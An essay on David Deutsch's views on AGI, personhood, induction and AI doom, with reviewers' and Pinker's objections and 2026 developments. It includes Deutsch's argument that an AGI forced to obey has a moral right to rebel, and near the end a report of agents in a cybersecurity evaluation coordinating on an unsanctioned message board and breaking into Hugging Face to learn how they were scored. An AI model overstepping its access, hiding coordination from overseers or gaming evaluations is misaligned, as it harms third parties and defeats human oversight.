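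He does not promise that things will go well. He told Peach that new knowledge always brings "many horrible unintended consequences", which people then have to solve too. He distinguishes prediction, which is based on a good explanation, from prophecy, which is an attempt to know things that depend on future discoveries. Nobody in 1900 could have forecast the next century's energy supply, because scientists had only just discovered radioactivity. When Walker pointed out that Deutsch seems to promise immortality within a few lifetimes in the book, Deutsch said that if he had written it as a prophecy, he was wrong.

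The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing beads from an urn that contains a few black ones, any of which would destroy civilisation. Deutsch answers that each white bead reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge protects us, and fundamental knowledge protects us even against dangers we haven't met. He says that a little more knowledge of hygiene or irrigation would have saved many past civilisations, and that none has been destroyed by too much science.

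Under Deutsch's own rules, we can't use that record to predict what the next discovery will do, and he offered it mainly as a reply to people who do reason from past frequencies. His optimism also includes no claim about timing. He himself worries that an asteroid could come from an unexpected direction and that we might need a fleet of nuclear-powered spaceships before we could build one.

### What reviewers thought

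The philosopher David Albert called *The Beginning of Infinity* "brilliant and exhilarating and profoundly eccentric" in a New York Times review, quoted at length in *An intriguing new book* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011). He advised readers to treat it as a great meandering conversation, because it was nothing like the rigorous system Deutsch seemed to think he had written. Albert also called it "simply, wildly, wrong" to say that many-worlds is the only explanation of quantum behaviour and that its opponents have fallen for bad philosophy. Like Deutsch, Albert is a realist about science, but he doubts that many-worlds explains the experiments at all.

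Berry, a physicist, recommended the book enthusiastically but considered many-worlds an extravagant violation of Occam's razor. He also questioned Deutsch's claim that progress took off in the West because its societies were open to criticism, and asked how that accounted for medieval Islamic and earlier Indian science. Barnum strongly recommended the book too, though he thought its treatment of twentieth-century philosophy "close to caricature".

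The dispute about induction matters more for AI than the others. If evidence can support general laws, a machine that finds patterns in data may be gaining knowledge of the world. Popper and Deutsch deny that evidence can do this, so in their view the machine is not gaining knowledge, however good its predictions become.

### "Creative Blocks"

Deutsch brought these ideas together in "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon. The Guardian ran a shorter version, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) republished.

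Deutsch starts by arguing that AGI must be possible because a universal computer could simulate a brain. Searle had objected that people once compared the mind to steam engines and telegraphs, and that the computer is just the latest metaphor. Deutsch answers that universality follows from the known laws of physics and is not a metaphor.

Conscious Entities questions whether universality reaches this far. No list of atoms defines what counts as a vehicle or a game, because those categories depend on purposes, and thinking may be similar. This is a difficulty for anyone designing a mind from scratch, but less of one for Deutsch's claim that artificial general intelligence is possible, since an exact simulation of a particular brain wouldn't need a definition of thinking.

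Deutsch wrote in 2012 that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. One LessWrong reader cited probabilistic graphical models, which let programs reason under uncertainty, as an important advance. They can't count as progress under Deutsch's definition, because a program either creates explanations or it doesn't, and improving at anything else brings it no closer to AGI. His verdict therefore depends more on his theory of what AGI is than on what researchers had built.

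Deutsch blames bad philosophy for the failure. He rejects the expectation that self-awareness will be the breakthrough, saying that programmers could easily make a computer recognise itself in a mirror, but that the ability would be useless. He also criticises those who treat a mind as a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas, which he likens to trying to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours.

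He also argues that nobody can specify an AGI by listing the outputs it should produce. A programmer can do that for a program that converts temperatures, but to list acceptable explanations of dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity, she would first have to discover them. A LessWrong reader suggested generating hypotheses at random and testing them against the data. Others replied that this would take impossibly long, and that nobody can program the ability to tell which guesses deserve a test.

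Deutsch was pessimistic about the field but did not think AGI was far off because of it. He argues that since humans can create explanations and apes can't, the relevant information must lie in the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees. He concedes that "just a single idea" may be missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. Another LessWrong reader noticed a gap in the genetic argument. Human intelligence might need four ingredients, three of which chimpanzees already have. The fourth could be small and still be useless to a programmer who lacked the other three.

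### Programs with rights

An AGI would be a person by Deutsch's definition, and he says denying it personhood because it runs on silicon would be racism. In his view, the person is the running program, not the computer, so taking the computer away would be murder, or at least false imprisonment. "Programming" an AGI that is already running would be a form of education, and forcing ideas on it would be brainwashing.

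Many philosophers would first ask whether the program can suffer. When Cowen raised this, Deutsch said the capacity to suffer was probably the same as the capacity to explain, and that he would have to change his mind about several things if the two were different. His case for rights therefore relies on a link between explaining and suffering that he has not established.

He also raises puzzles that he does not solve. If someone copies an AGI onto several computers and the copies are still executing identical steps, they may be one person or many, with one vote or many. Deleting one could be murder or a minor assault. A rogue programmer might also create billions of different AGIs, all of them people with rights. Deutsch told Cowen that we rightly give Einstein no more votes than anyone else. But if each AGI also gets a vote, whoever owns the most computers could decide an election.

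### Could a human think anything an AGI could?

Deutsch's view that humans and AGIs are one kind of being depends on more than universal computation. In *David Deutsch's worldview*, Gervet separates the hardware claim that human brains are universal computers from the software claim that human explanations are universal. The hardware claim is fairly uncontroversial. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) makes the stronger claim that humans could think anything an AGI could, given equal speed and memory, because an AGI's thoughts are computations and a person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation.

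But carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. A person could work through an AGI's program by hand while it proves a new theorem, follow every rule correctly, and have no idea what the theorem is about. If anyone understands the theorem, it is the AGI she is simulating.

Deutsch would then return to his argument that a limit to understanding would be supernatural. But cats can't understand calculus because of their brains, which is a natural limit, and human brains might have limits too. Deutsch answers that cats create no explanations at all, whereas a being that can create some can keep improving its language, notation and tools. This conjecture is reasonable and fits the history of science, but he has no proof of it comparable to his 1985 theorem.

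Even if he is right, his claim applies only "given equal speed and memory", and that condition matters a great deal. A person doing one step per second would need about 32 million years to work through what a computer doing 10^15 steps per second does in one second. An AGI that thought only a thousand times faster than people would fit 19 years of thinking into a week. In a struggle for money or power, its opponents would gain little from being able to understand its plans eventually. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) has complained that Deutsch's abstractions make him forget "more down-to-earth issues" in AI safety, and speed seems to be one of them.

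Deutsch replies that technology can equalise speed and memory, since people could extend their brains with the kind of hardware that AGIs run on. This assumes that the technology arrives in time and that the people or AGIs who get it first will share it. It also assumes that the added hardware would speed up the person's own thinking, because someone who only consults a fast computer still reads and decides at human speed.

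Moving the whole mind onto faster hardware would solve that problem, and Deutsch's philosophy allows it. He told Cowen that there is nothing to him except the program running in his brain. But he also said he wouldn't want to be the first person to use a Star Trek transporter, and that he doesn't entirely know whether an identical copy of him would be him.

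## His case against AI doom, the objections, and the AI systems of 2026

Deutsch answers the fear of a machine beyond human understanding by claiming that people could think anything an AGI could. Another fear is that an AGI would understand people and harm them anyway. In the version of his 2012 essay that the Oxford Martin School republished, he mentioned people who wonder whether to welcome robot overlords. He also mentioned those who want to build in rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, so that a machine can never harm a human, or to stop AGIs from deciding to turn the universe into paperclips. He wrote that this was "not the problem."

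Bostrom imagined a powerful AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which treats everything within reach, including people, as raw material. Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) argues that such stories reveal more about our intuitions and fears than about AI. Deutsch instead argued that a single exceptionally creative person has always been able to do thousands of times as much good or evil as most people, so the danger is not special to AGIs. For him, the important question was how to organise society so that good ideas keep defeating evil ones, when our idea of "good" also needs improving. He called enslaving all intelligence a catastrophically wrong answer, and said enslaving only the kinds that don't look like us was not much better.

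### From chess engines to free minds

Deutsch developed this argument in his 2019 essay "Beyond Reward and Punishment", which starts by explaining how ordinary AI works. A chess program has to find, in an enormous tree of possible continuations, one that ends in checkmate or, failing that, a draw. No computer can search the whole tree. According to Deutsch, every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more tightly to the branches likely to reach that goal.

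A chess engine can't have the idea of giving up a win for a more interesting position, inventing a new game or refusing to play, because its designers made it good at chess by excluding such ideas. An AGI would need the opposite treatment. It could learn to win at chess, but it could also do any of those other things. Deutsch regards goals as ideas like any others, which a thinker invents and revises. It follows that nobody could prove in advance what an AGI will never think, and they would have to run it to find out.

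He therefore compares making an AGI to raising a child. He had long thought about child-raising and had helped Sarah Fitz-Claridge found Taking Children Seriously, a movement that opposes making children do things against their will. In the essay he says that creating an AGI that cannot help playing chess would be as immoral as raising a child who cannot choose his own path in life. He says a stream of external rewards and punishments would be "poison" to an AGI, and he expects that testing one during its development could be counterproductive or immoral. To show the difficulty, he imagines schools teaching disobedience as a compulsory subject.

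Deutsch argues that an AGI forced to obey its makers would be a slave with a moral right to rebel, and that sooner or later some AGIs would rebel. To guard against this, he would give them full human rights and the same membership of an open society as everyone else. He thinks people in such societies mostly keep their promises for reasons other than fear of punishment.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in the same book that an AGI could not make a credible promise, because software with a backup has little to fear. Deutsch answered that a running copy needs hardware and a share of the original's possessions, and that courts could fine an AGI. He compared an AGI that used a copy to escape blame to a gangster boss who sends minions to commit his crimes, and said the law already has ways of dealing with such a boss.

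Deutsch acknowledges that "AGIs could be very dangerous—exactly as humans are," and he expects some of them to be criminals. According to an introduction to the essay, several other contributors to the book would consider it dangerous to give AGIs so much freedom.

Deutsch also uses human prehistory to answer the paperclip story. He believes early humans rarely used their creativity to innovate because their cultures trained children to conform so thoroughly that adults could not aspire to anything new. Since forcing creativity into one channel makes it worse at dealing with surprises, he expects a failed AGI project to stagnate rather than transform the planet. But he also says that people in these static cultures knew enough to become the top predator, so a mind can fall far short of its potential and still dominate its surroundings.

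### What he has said since ChatGPT

In late 2023 Walker recorded a conversation between Deutsch and the psychologist Steven Pinker, *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch said he didn't want to lose ChatGPT just because somebody thinks it will kill us, and he called the fear of AI doom a passing fad. He found a runaway AI that keeps improving its own hardware especially implausible, because better hardware requires experiments, which take time however fast the AI thinks. He thought a slave revolt was the most plausible way AGI could bring doom, but he guessed that people would avoid the mistake of enslaving AGIs.

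He has become a heavy user of LLMs. On *Strange Loop*, a podcast by the software company Sana, he said they help him write perhaps twice as fast. He expects AI to speed up progress as printing and the internet did. He complained that people take him to be "down on LLMs". He thinks they are going in a great direction, but one that is "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI.

One of the hosts asked Deutsch what a sign of AGI would be. He said it would be a published theory of what general intelligence is, not something in the machine, and that programmers could then write a program that has it. He saw no sign of this and found that frustrating.

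He gave Altman a rather different answer on 24 September 2025, when Altman was collecting an award at the Berlin headquarters of the publishing company Axel Springer. According to Telecom Live's *Would that be enough to convince you*, which draws on a Business Insider report, the publisher Mathias Döpfner asked Altman about his favourite book, then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch live from Oxford.

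Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, "GPT-8", had solved quantum gravity, the problem behind Deutsch's doctoral work. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes him as saying that the model could also describe how it had done so, what problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on that one. Its answers would still look like a language model's output. Asked whether that would convince him, Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

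Deutsch cares more about the story than the solution, but news headlines reduced his point to solving quantum gravity. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story". He added that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, and only secondarily about turning them into actions.

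Deutsch has conceded that something that looks like an LLM from the outside could be an AGI, and that its achievements and its account of them could persuade him. This seems to conflict with his remark that the sign wouldn't be in the machine. Perhaps he means that people need the theory to build an AGI but could recognise one without it, since in 2019 he agreed with Turing that we would know an AGI when we saw one.

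He has not conceded that any existing system qualifies. The University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme lists him as the speaker for "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence" on 30 July 2026.

### Harm without a person

A program might do enormous damage without being a person. It could help someone design a virus even if it never created an explanation in Deutsch's sense. He accepts part of this objection. In the 2019 essay, he wrote that the existential dangers from new knowledge come from weapons in the hands of "the enemies of civilization", and he counted mentally warped AGIs as only one such weapon.

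He told Walker that the safety of ordinary AI is a real issue but a "much more boring" one, like the safety of driverless cars. The public argues about how much safer than human drivers the cars must be, and engineers then build them to that standard. He said that no technology is completely safe, and recalled that a steam locomotive killed a member of parliament on the first day of its public demonstration. He compared research on AGI safety to research on starship safety, because nobody knows what technology either would use.

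Walker asked about the most reckless developers, and about companies that might cut corners to reach AGI first. Pinker answered that building a sophisticated system takes a large network of people, subject to the ordinary constraints of any institution, and Deutsch agreed. But the companies in such a race are also large institutions. Car crashes also happen one at a time, so engineers can learn from each. Deutsch's optimism relies on people correcting their mistakes, so the hardest case for him is a mistake that leaves nobody to correct it.

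He also refuses to put a probability on AI doom. He argues that answering "zero" means claiming that no evidence could change your mind, while anyone who answers "one in a million" will be told that this is far too high for the end of humanity and that they must now accept any measure to prevent it. Deutsch has a point, because an infinite loss can seem to justify anything, but declining to name a number doesn't make the danger smaller. As he says, it is better to discuss what would happen if somebody built a particular kind of machine.

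### Can an AGI keep a fixed goal?

Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A brilliant planner might care only about paperclips, and learning all about human morality would give it no reason to adopt that morality.

Deutsch's philosophy has persuaded some people who used to find the case for AI doom convincing. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by a reader of Bostrom who regarded AI as humanity's greatest threat for about a decade. Deutsch's work convinced the writer that the usual argument is wrong about knowledge, prediction and personhood.

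Pinker thinks the paperclip scenario is "preposterous", but he used its premise, that goals are independent of intelligence, against Deutsch's argument that enslaved AIs would revolt. He granted that people were wrong to say human slaves were content, but asked why a machine would want freedom unless somebody had programmed it to. Deutsch replied that a creative machine can't be obedient, because nobody knows in advance what ideas a problem will require. Returning to his example of energy in 1900, he said that a machine that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power.

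Pinker accepted this for knowledge and asked why it should also apply to goals. Deutsch said the machine would have to choose between steam engines, electrochemistry and solar energy, and would need values to do so. He said that if it couldn't change those values, it would eventually reach a dead end.

The example doesn't show that a mind can change its deepest aims. An inventor can give up steam for sunlight, and even change her mind about what makes a good power station, while still wanting plentiful electricity. Deutsch could reply that a creative mind can criticise any of its ideas, including its deepest aims, and people do sometimes abandon the aims they grew up with. But this reply is a conjecture about all possible minds based on the only kind we know. If it is true, an AGI that can outgrow an obsession with paperclips can also outgrow a commitment to living peacefully with humans.

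### Raising a mind unlike ours

Much therefore depends on upbringing. Deutsch told Walker that no method of raising people is foolproof, but at most about one child in 100 million becomes a serious danger to society. He thinks we could do better with AGIs, because their makers would have a stake in society's survival and would know they were doing something new.

Children, however, begin weak and depend on adults for years. They also inherit emotions that evolved in social animals, such as affection and shame, and an AGI might have none of these. Deutsch answers in the 2019 essay that all thinking beings must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, so we need human concepts such as culture and morality to understand any of them. He also expects AGIs to have feelings. But minds that learn in the same way can still begin with very different traits, and some humans become murderers even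 though all humans learn in the same way.

His figure of one in 100 million is also less reassuring for AGIs, because people could make them in large numbers. A billion AGIs would include ten serious dangers, and those ten might copy themselves. Deutsch argued on *Strange Loop* that copying would be rare because an AGI would own the computer it ran on, would need permission to use anyone else's, and would have to compete with an exact copy for the same dream job. These are good reasons for a law-abiding AGI not to copy itself, but a criminal one could steal the computers.

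Pinker would rather build AIs as tools than as "agents or rivals". We can't prove what an AGI will never think, and for anyone who shares Pinker's preference, that is a reason not to make one. Deutsch can reply that the same is true of every child, and we still have children. But we have long experience of raising children and none of raising AGIs.

### The proofs and break-ins of 2026

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day, the proof was also in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI published both versions, as it describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The result implies two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension.

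Deutsch's old suspicion that a program's answers may be its programmer's doesn't apply here, because no human had a proof to give it. The result is also hard to reconcile with his remark to Pinker that machines will run into a brick wall if their makers confine them to a given goal. Systems of a type he considers uncreative found a proof after mathematicians had been stuck for 35 years.

Deutsch could still compare the proof to a checkmate, because people had already stated the conjecture and a computer can check whether a proof of it is correct. On *Strange Loop* he contrasted tasks that have a well-defined objective with gardening, where the gardener figures out what the garden should be while working on it.

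The sociologist Harry Collins makes a similar distinction in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He accepts that computers can make discoveries beyond human powers in a closed space, such as a game with fixed rules or a set of clean data, but he thinks science also requires belonging to a community that invents new language for problems nobody foresaw. In the 1980s, people claimed that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but Collins points out that its data already fitted those laws.

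The comparison with checkmate doesn't settle whether the models created knowledge. If mathematicians can learn from the proof why waves behave as the conjecture says, it contains explanatory knowledge by Deutsch's definition, whatever produced it. But the proof doesn't show that a machine decided for itself which problem was worth solving, the part of Altman's question that Deutsch cares about most.

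In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Deutsch's theory predicts such a gap, but so does the simpler idea that training works best when answers are easy to check. If the simpler idea is right, better training might close the gap, but if Deutsch is right, more training of the same kind will never close it.

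The break-ins also bear on Deutsch's 2019 description of all computer programs to date as "Totally Obedient Morons" (TOMs), because they have no idea what they are doing or why. An AGI, he said, would be a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application" (DATA). In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

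The agents were not obedient in any ordinary sense, but Deutsch could say that they were still obeying their training, since METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. That aim is very different from seeking freedom, so the episode is poor evidence that AI systems are becoming people or that a slave revolt is coming.

But if that counts as obedience, obedience doesn't make an AI safe. Programs that break into another company's computers to find out how a test is scored resemble Bostrom's paperclip machine much more than Deutsch's rebellious slave, although the harm was far from catastrophic. Deutsch's comparison with driverless cars also looks weaker, because the break-in happened during a test, when engineers are supposed to find out whether a system is safe.
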